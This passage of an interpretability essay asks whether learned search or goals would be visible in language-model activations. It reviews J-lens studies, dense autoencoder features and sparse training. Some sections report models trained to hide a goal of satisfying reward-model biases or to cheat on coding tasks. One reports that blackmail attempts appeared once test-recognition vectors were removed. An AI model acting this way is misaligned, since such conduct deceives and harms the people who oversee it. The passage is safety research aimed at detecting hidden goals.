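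The choice of tool may also matter. An average difference includes everything that separates two sets of activations, whereas a dictionary can change only what one of its features represents. *Planning or Improvisation?* acknowledges that its dictionary could have missed a plan in a more distributed or abstract form. It also suggests that planning at the newline may first appear in models somewhere between 2.6 billion weights and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

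### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In all these studies, the researchers already know which plan to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead look for any concept that a model is ready to put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked important results on other Claude models. Their title refers to global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once.

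For each layer, they measured how a small change in the vector at one position alters the final layer's vectors at that position and all later ones. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t. The matrix J_ℓ converts a change at layer ℓ into the average change it causes at the end of the network, and the matrix W_U turns the final vector into a score for each token. Multiplying the two matrices gives one direction for each token, called a J-lens vector. Activation along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token now or later. The averaging matters because a single prompt would mix the model's general readiness to say a word with how it happened to use the word in that prompt.

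A layer has more J-lens vectors than dimensions, and together they usually span the whole space. Almost any activation is therefore some combination of them. The J-space contains only the activations that are a sum of a few J-lens vectors with no negative weights:

x = a_1·v_1 + … + a_k·v_k, with every a_i ≥ 0

The limit on the number of vectors, k, determines how much of the space counts as J-space. For example, with three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, the J-space is three rays if k is 1 and the whole plane if k is 2. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow at most 25 vectors because they found about that many meaningfully active at once, though they call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

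Measured this way, the J-space is small. In the middle layers, about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, a typical position has around 25 active J-lens vectors, which account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The J-space holds almost nothing meaningful before those layers, and after them it mostly reflects the next token.

Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate thoughts. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, counting a word as present if it ranked highly in any middle layer. In a single layer, only one or two were present. When the list had 80 words from one category, nearly all of them were present after the model had read only the first few. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents the category by using its members' vectors together.

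### Swapping one thought for another

In one test, researchers asked the model to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens vector for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced its contribution with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the answer implied by the new concept in 70% of attempts on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5.

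The same is true of a planned rhyme. Given a first line ending in "night", the model had "fight" active at the start of the second line, which it ended with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" made it write "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too, as it had in the carrot poem. This is a single example, but it connects the planned words of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more general kind of representation.

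A concept also has a large representation outside the J-space, which might have determined the answers. To test this, the researchers took 90 questions, found the model's full direction for each hidden intermediate concept by comparing prompts, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The J-space part held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from re-entering the J-space. Most of the concept's representation therefore has little influence on this kind of reasoning.

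Other tasks bypass the J-space. After the model read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed its answer when asked which language the passage was in, and made it name Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across the widest band of layers cut accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero, but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Removal reduced accuracy on maths problems much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

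A model might carry out a well-practised plan without using the J-space, just as it can continue a Spanish text without it, so a search there could miss the plan. Gurnee and colleagues say that a heavily reinforced bad habit could escape notice in the same way. They also note that the lens has a vector only for concepts that fit in one token, so it registers "blackmail" as "black". Their methods for longer phrases partly solve this but need more preparation. The lens shows which concepts are active but not how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear as a list. Some readings make no sense to the researchers, and they don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

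A list of concepts does not fully specify a plan. "Move the knight, then take the queen" contains the same concepts as "take the knight, then move the queen", so a reading that only lists concepts could identify every part of a plan without identifying the plan itself.

### Is the J-space a reserved region?

The definition of the J-space supports the idea that active thoughts are in superposition, but not that they have a region set aside for them. Taken alone, a small, influential set of concepts sounds like the dedicated dimensions predicted by the view that learned search would be easy to find, or like a region set aside for active thoughts that are in superposition inside it.

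There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so most of them must overlap with others. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that if a model's activations are sparse sums of a large set of feature directions, the J-lens vectors are one subset of those directions, with each vector tied to a token.

A reserved region would also need dimensions that other features don't use. In the middle layers, the J-lens vectors spread over most of the available dimensions, leaving no large set for the rest of the network's features. The vectors are confined to a few dimensions only in the early layers, where the J-space carries nothing meaningful.

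The J-space is unusual in its connections. In the middle layers, the next layer's neurons amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but they don't do this for the output directions of individual neurons. Some attention heads specialise in copying J-lens content from one position to another. After the researchers removed the 1% of heads that do this most strongly, the model's success rate at reporting a concept they had planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Removing these heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

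Other features could still interfere less with the J-space than chance would predict. A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, gives a reason to suspect this. The earlier estimate for continuous thoughts, that a vector of width d can hold about d/(8·ln N) of N possible items, counts only interference among the items themselves. If the items make up a tenth of the activity and the rest acts like random noise, the limit falls tenfold, to

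k = 0.1 · d / (8 · ln N)

For a model with the width and vocabulary of Gemma-3-27B, this lowers the number of items from about 54 to about 5, well below the 25 active vectors that Gurnee and colleagues measured. The Claude models may be much wider. Several vectors may also stand for one concept, so the model need not read each one exactly. Or the other features may interfere with the J-lens vectors less than random directions would, which would weakly reserve space for those vectors without dedicating any dimensions to them.

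Gurnee and colleagues report that few of the features found by sparse autoencoders resemble a short sum of J-lens vectors. But a feature that doesn't resemble such a sum can still overlap slightly with thousands of J-lens vectors. Measuring the total overlap would show how much the rest of the network interferes with these vectors.

### Goals that last through a task

A planned rhyme is finished within a line, but a goal may have to guide a model through a long task. If the goal's feature were active throughout the task, it would be dense, and the theory would favour giving it a dedicated dimension, provided its value varied.

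A language model may not need to keep a goal active throughout a task. Attention lets each position look up what earlier positions represented, so, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, the J-space doesn't have to carry information forward. A goal stated in the prompt could therefore be active only where the model reads it and at the few later points where the model uses it. Its features would then be sparse, even though the goal guided the whole task.

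When told to, the model can keep a concept active while copying unrelated text. When it was asked to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was active partway through the word "crookedly", along with words such as "thinking". So an instruction can stay active beyond the words that state it, though only for a sentence.

The best evidence for a lasting goal comes from a model that researchers trained to have one. The model was trained to believe that the reward models used in training have certain biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and to satisfy these biases secretly. When Gurnee and colleagues read the J-lens at the start of its answers, "reward" or "bias" was consistently among the 25 strongest tokens, even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal. The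 logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues used on the chess network, showed neither word in the model that had the goal.

A trained-in goal shows up here, whereas the maze agent's habit of running to the corner left no representation that an edit could remove. The goal appears through the vectors for ordinary words, which the model presumably also uses when a text is about rewards or bias. This suggests that the goal has no direction of its own.

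A second model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, showed a similar but narrower pattern. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were active as it began to answer ordinary coding requests, but not other requests. They were already active after it had trained on documents describing the cheating, before it had practised cheating itself. Training on coding tasks strengthened this activity, and later safety training only partly removed it.

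These readings show that the words are active but not whether they drive the behaviour. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 faced a staged opportunity for blackmail. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none before the removal, so its recognition of the test had been keeping it from doing so. The researchers report no comparable test of whether removing "reward" and "bias" would stop the model with the hidden goal from favouring chocolate.

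They also looked for the hidden goal only at the start of each answer. To learn how a model stores a lasting goal, researchers would have to follow it through a long task, count the positions where its features are active, and measure how much their directions overlap with others. The easy-to-find view would gain support if the goal was active throughout and had little overlap. The goal would be much harder to recognise if it appeared only at decisions, through directions that served many other purposes.

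## Whether a dedicated dimension is exposed by a transparency constraint

Measurements of overlap could show that a lasting goal, or some variable in a search, has a dimension to itself, but the search would be easy to find only if a transparency constraint or a tool such as a sparse autoencoder also exposed that dimension. These methods might not expose it. Several always-active variables can occupy dimensions that no other features use and still be impossible to tell apart, and a penalty on activity falls more heavily on them than on rare features. Even when researchers find the right direction, they may not learn what the search is for.

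### Clean dimensions with unknown axes

Suppose a network's search always keeps track of two numbers, the score s₁ of the best plan so far and the number s₂ of plans it still has to check. It stores them along two directions of length 1, w₁ and w₂, which are at right angles to each other and to everything else. Both numbers have a capacity of 1, and the stored vector is

h = s₁·w₁ + s₂·w₂

Now let u₁ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and u₂ = (w₁ − w₂)/√2. The same vector is also

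h = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 · u₁ + (s₁ − s₂)/√2 · u₂

Both formulas reproduce every activation exactly from two perpendicular directions, but the directions in the second are blends of the score and the count. Any other rotation of the axes works equally well, so someone who studies only the activations can find the plane that the search occupies, but cannot tell which directions in it represent the score and the count. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about word embeddings. Applying a random invertible transformation to the embeddings and undoing it in the next layer's weights would not change the model's behavior.

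Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, has the same problem. If the best score and the number of unchecked plans are uncorrelated and one varies more than the other, the method recovers w₁ and w₂. But the score tends to rise as the count falls. If the two have equal variance and a correlation of −0.5, the method returns the blends u₁ and u₂.

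Rare features mostly avoid this problem. If two independent features are each active on 1% of inputs, then 99.5% of the inputs that activate either feature activate only one. Nearly all the activations therefore lie along two lines, which reveal the axes. The share falls to two thirds if each feature is active on half of inputs, and to zero if both are always active.

Sparse autoencoders and activity penalties exploit this pattern by favouring descriptions with little total activity. A rare feature that is active alone with a value of 1 has a total activity of 1 on the true axes and 1.41 on the blended ones, so the penalty favours the true axes. When features are always active, the same preference can favour the wrong axes. If the two values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average total activity is 1 on the true axes and 0.94 on the blended ones. This calculation is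 not from the literature, but it implies that a tool minimising total activity would choose the blend. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* acknowledges a similar risk. Dense dictionary entries are active together so often that they might cover the right dimensions without lining up with the model's own directions.

An investigator can sometimes identify the axes from the rest of the network. If a later neuron compares only the score with a threshold, its incoming weights point along w₁. The Sokoban player's gates provide this kind of evidence because they multiply individual channels together. Some uses, such as erasing the whole plane, don't require the axes because the effect is the same whichever axes an investigator chooses.

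### About a hundred dense directions

The best evidence on always-active directions in a language model comes from the same study of dense entries. It mainly covers Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion weights, and an entry counted as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. The last layer had about 105 dense entries, a total inferred from the 21 entries, or 20%, that promoted or suppressed words beginning with a particular letter. Because many dense entries come in opposite pairs, they may cover only about half as many directions.

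The researchers sorted the entries they could explain into six classes.

| Class | What the entries track | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Mostly early layers, though distance from the start of the text appears throughout |
| Context-binding | The topic of the current stretch of text | Mainly middle layers |
| Nullspace | Parts of the activations with little direct effect on the next word, some of which control how certain the prediction is | Mainly the last layers |
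| Alphabet | The first letter of the next word | Last layer |
| Meaningful word | Whether the word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Principal component | The single direction along which the activations vary most | Throughout, usually as one opposite pair |

No class covers plans or goals, but the researchers explained fewer than half of the dense entries. They suspect that some of the rest are blends of several sparse features, but a running search could also be among them.

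The context-binding directions come closest to what a search might need. One opposite pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the hunt for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test this, the researchers pushed the model's activations towards one side of a pair and asked another language model which concept the resulting text matched. For the 11 pairs they list, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when it saw examples from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when it saw examples from other texts. The researchers suggest that such a direction works like a register that holds the current topic, though they can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words. A search could store its current target this way, in a direction that would be dense and easy to find but that no single label would describe.

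Some researchers regard dense entries as flaws in the autoencoder and add a training penalty to remove them. If the entries reflect real parts of the model, as the evidence suggests, this penalty would hide the directions where a constantly running search is most likely to appear.

### What an always-active feature pays

A penalty on the model itself raises a different problem. The most common kind, an L1 penalty, adds a constant λ times the total size of the activations to the training loss. If a feature is active with probability p and has an average size of m when active, the penalty on it is

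λ · p · m

A feature active on every input has an average L1 penalty 1,000 times that of a feature active on 0.1% of inputs, if both are equally strong when active. With λ = 0.1 and active values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalties are 0.05 and 0.00005.

The pressure on persistent computation is weaker than this suggests, because the network also loses more by giving up a feature it uses all the time. In the toy network's loss, with an importance of 1, dropping the always-active feature adds 0.083 even if the bias supplies its average, while dropping the rare feature adds 0.00033. The always-active feature therefore incurs 1,000 times the penalty but prevents 250 times as much error, so its penalty per unit of error prevented is four times as large. This comparison and the calculations that follow are not from the literature.

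The network can also reduce the penalty by letting the bias supply the average. One neuron then records how far the value is above the average, and another records how far it is below. This halves the total activity. The neurons can also ignore small deviations. With λ = 0.1, the best arrangement of this kind leaves both neurons inactive on 10% of inputs and each neuron active on 45%. The penalty would thus turn an always-active feature into two features that are each active less than half the time, much like the opposite pairs in autoencoders.

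In this arrangement, the network drops the always-active feature once λ reaches that feature's importance, and drops a rare feature once λ reaches twice the rare feature's importance. A search variable more than twice as important as a typical rare feature would therefore survive a stronger penalty than the rare feature would.

So far, the calculation holds the weights fixed. If training can change them, the network can halve a neuron's activation and double its outgoing weights, which leaves the output the same and cuts the penalty in half. Weight decay limits this, since it makes large weights expensive. Suppose that a neuron has an incoming weight of s and an outgoing weight of 1/s, and that weight decay adds γ(s² + 1/s²) to the loss. If the activity penalty is c·s and much stronger than the weight decay, the best scale is about

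s = (2γ/c)^(1/3)

A feature with 1,000 times the penalty of the rare feature would then shrink to a tenth of the rare feature's size. It would carry the same information, but an investigator who looked only for large activations might miss it.

A network that may keep only its k largest neuron activations, by contrast, gains nothing by shrinking a variable, because a smaller value is more likely to be dropped. A variable that is always active would take up one of the k places on every input. If k is in the hundreds, a few variables that control the whole output would probably be worth the places they take up.

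In theory, then, a persistent computation could shrink, move into biases or weights, or survive despite the full penalty. Researchers have seen the second outcome in toy networks, where the bias can absorb a feature that never varies. They have also seen persistent computations survive, though the clearest example is not a search. Shrinking to escape the penalty remains a prediction.

### Readable neurons with an unreadable remainder

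The example of survival comes from an attempt to train readable networks before sparse autoencoders were widely used on language models. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) wanted monosemantic neurons, meaning neurons that each respond to a single feature. They compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix and trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover them. Each feature was active on one input in 64, so about eight were active at a time.

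Jermyn and colleagues found that networks with the same loss could differ greatly in how monosemantic their neurons were. At a low learning rate, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features, while at a high one, 508 of the 512 features had at least one neuron to themselves. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which filter out interference, so the researchers started every bias near −1 and let it drift slowly upwards. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate that they tried, without raising the loss. A well-tuned L1 penalty on the activations worked about as well, but too strong a penalty hurt performance and too weak a penalty left more polysemantic neurons.

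Even the most readable networks kept a group of polysemantic neurons. There were 33 of them when the input had 32 dimensions, 65 when it had 64 and 130 when it had 128. Their positive biases kept them active by default. Jermyn and colleagues multiplied the neurons' incoming weights by their outgoing ones and found that together they computed a nearly linear function, which raised each output slightly in proportion to its input. This made the network's estimates more accurate, because a feature that seems absent may still be present.

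These neurons probably stayed unreadable because of the rotation problem. Any set of neurons that covers the 64 dimensions can compute the same linear function, so training doesn't favor a set in which each neuron has a meaning. The neurons made sense only as a group. A search wouldn't be linear, but parts of it might be, such as a running total. If those parts ran on every input, a similar group could compute them inside a network that otherwise looked readable.

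The researchers also varied how often the features were active. Monosemantic neurons were most common when each feature was active on about 3% of inputs. Almost none remained at around 25%, when a typical input contained twice as many active features as the network had input dimensions. Because this experiment made every feature dense, it doesn't show what would happen if search were dense and the other features were rare.

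### Penalties on connections

A penalty on weights does not depend on how often the network uses them. A connection that matters on every input is penalized the same as one that matters on 0.1% of inputs, although it may reduce the loss far more. Weight-sparse training, which forces most weights to zero, should therefore discourage a persistent search less than an activity penalty would. According to the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, it also has a big advantage for readability because it guarantees that the parts of the network interact sparsely, with no weights that exist only as interference. However, the resulting models take a lot of compute to train.

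The published results reveal little about circuits that a network needs on most inputs, because the methods focus on narrow behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* studies 20 small Python tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. The researchers isolated each circuit by freezing every other part of the network at its average activation. Freezing a part whose output barely changes has little effect, so this method could leave that part out of the circuit even if the network depends on it.

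The researchers also gave the network a dense table of how often each token follows another, and added the entry for the latest token to every prediction. Without the table, the sparse weights would have had to memorise these statistics, which the network needs on every token. The table is easy to understand, but the researchers had to add it by hand, which they could do only because they knew in advance what this persistent computation was. They couldn't do the same for a search they didn't know about.

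Two details suggest that simple persistent signals can be readable in such a network. In the string-closing circuit, one of the signals that control attention seemed to be constant. Fixing it at a single value on all the training text raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as removing it did. Other attention signals grew steadily through the text, which made the network attend more to recent tokens. Both kinds of signal are always active and sit in single channels, much like the position directions in Gemma, but neither involves a plan.

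In a later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to cover a wider range of inputs. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the predictions changed. A language model then proposed rules for when the weight mattered, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". The researchers tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect in the first case and at most 25% in the second. After repeated tests on new text, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had a rule that passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

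The test also required each rule to apply to no more than half of the positions in the text, because otherwise "always" would have been a perfect but empty explanation for every weight. But "always" might be the correct rule for a weight that helps to run a constant search. If the weight's effect is spread evenly over the text, the best permitted rule can recover only about half of it, so the weight fails the test. The failing weights could therefore include those of a persistent search, mixed in with weights that have no clear function. The rules also usually refer only to a few neighbouring tokens and have trouble expressing anything that the network must remember across a text, such as a goal.

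Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments on weight-sparse transformers and presented evidence that the extracted circuits don't match what the models compute.

### Finding a direction and knowing its objective

Even if a constraint isolates one always-active direction, and changing that direction changes the network's plans, an investigator would still have to work out what the direction means. The usual method is to compare inputs on which a feature is active with inputs on which it isn't. An always-active feature is active on every input, so the investigator could learn only from changes in how strongly it activates.

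Those rises and falls may fit several objectives equally well. If the maze agent had a direction for how close a planned route came to its goal, that direction would have risen in training both for routes to the cheese and for routes to the top-right corner, because the cheese was always near that corner. No number of such mazes would have shown which of the two the agent was pursuing. An investigator would need mazes in which the cheese and the corner were far apart, and would have to suspect the corner before thinking to build them. The same difficulty would apply to the score of the best plan in any search, since an investigator couldn't tell from the score alone what made the plan good.

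Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from the presence of a property in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires researchers to change the feature and measure the effect on behaviour. They also report that autoencoders whose directions barely change from their random initial values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A plausible label for a dense direction, such as "progress towards the goal", should therefore carry little weight until someone has tested it on inputs that distinguish it from rival labels.

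An objective may also involve too many parts for one direction to represent. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented on the announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* to ask how the method would scale, since the circuits behind a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than a couple of neurons and attention channels. Even the paper's small circuits each took a researcher about a day of work.

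### A full list of features or a partial one

Elhage and colleagues set a much higher standard for safety. They argue that to be confident a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, researchers would need to identify and list all its features. Only a complete list can support a claim about what the model doesn't contain, including dangers that nobody thought to look for. Superposition makes such a list hard to produce. If a network had a privileged basis and no superposition, its features would line up with its neurons, and researchers could simply list the neurons.

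By this standard, finding one search in its own dimension proves little, because other features could still be in superposition, including a second objective that matters only in rare circumstances.

One reply is that a partial list is still useful if it covers the features that are active most often. A search that runs on most inputs must involve some dense features, unless everything in it that varies is made of sparse ones. Dense features are few enough to examine one by one. In Gemma 2 2B, there is some evidence that the autoencoder found nearly all of them, since new autoencoders trained with their dimensions removed found almost no others. The rotation problem doesn't affect this test, because the test doesn't depend on having the right axes. But it covers only one layer of one small model, and most of the dense features remain unexplained.

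*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* proposes training a sparse model to match a large one only on narrow but important kinds of input, such as those involving deception or goal-seeking. The researchers think that understanding a frontier model on everything it was trained on would take too many resources. Their approach could reveal features that are rare overall, but only if researchers already know which inputs bring them out.

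Of the two models trained to have bad habits, the first had a hidden goal that showed up even in its answers to unrelated questions, so a survey of its most active features might have revealed it. The second model's cheating left a trace only on coding requests. If these made up one in 1,000 of the survey's inputs, that trace would rank among thousands of other rare features, and an investigator would probably find it only by looking specifically at coding requests.
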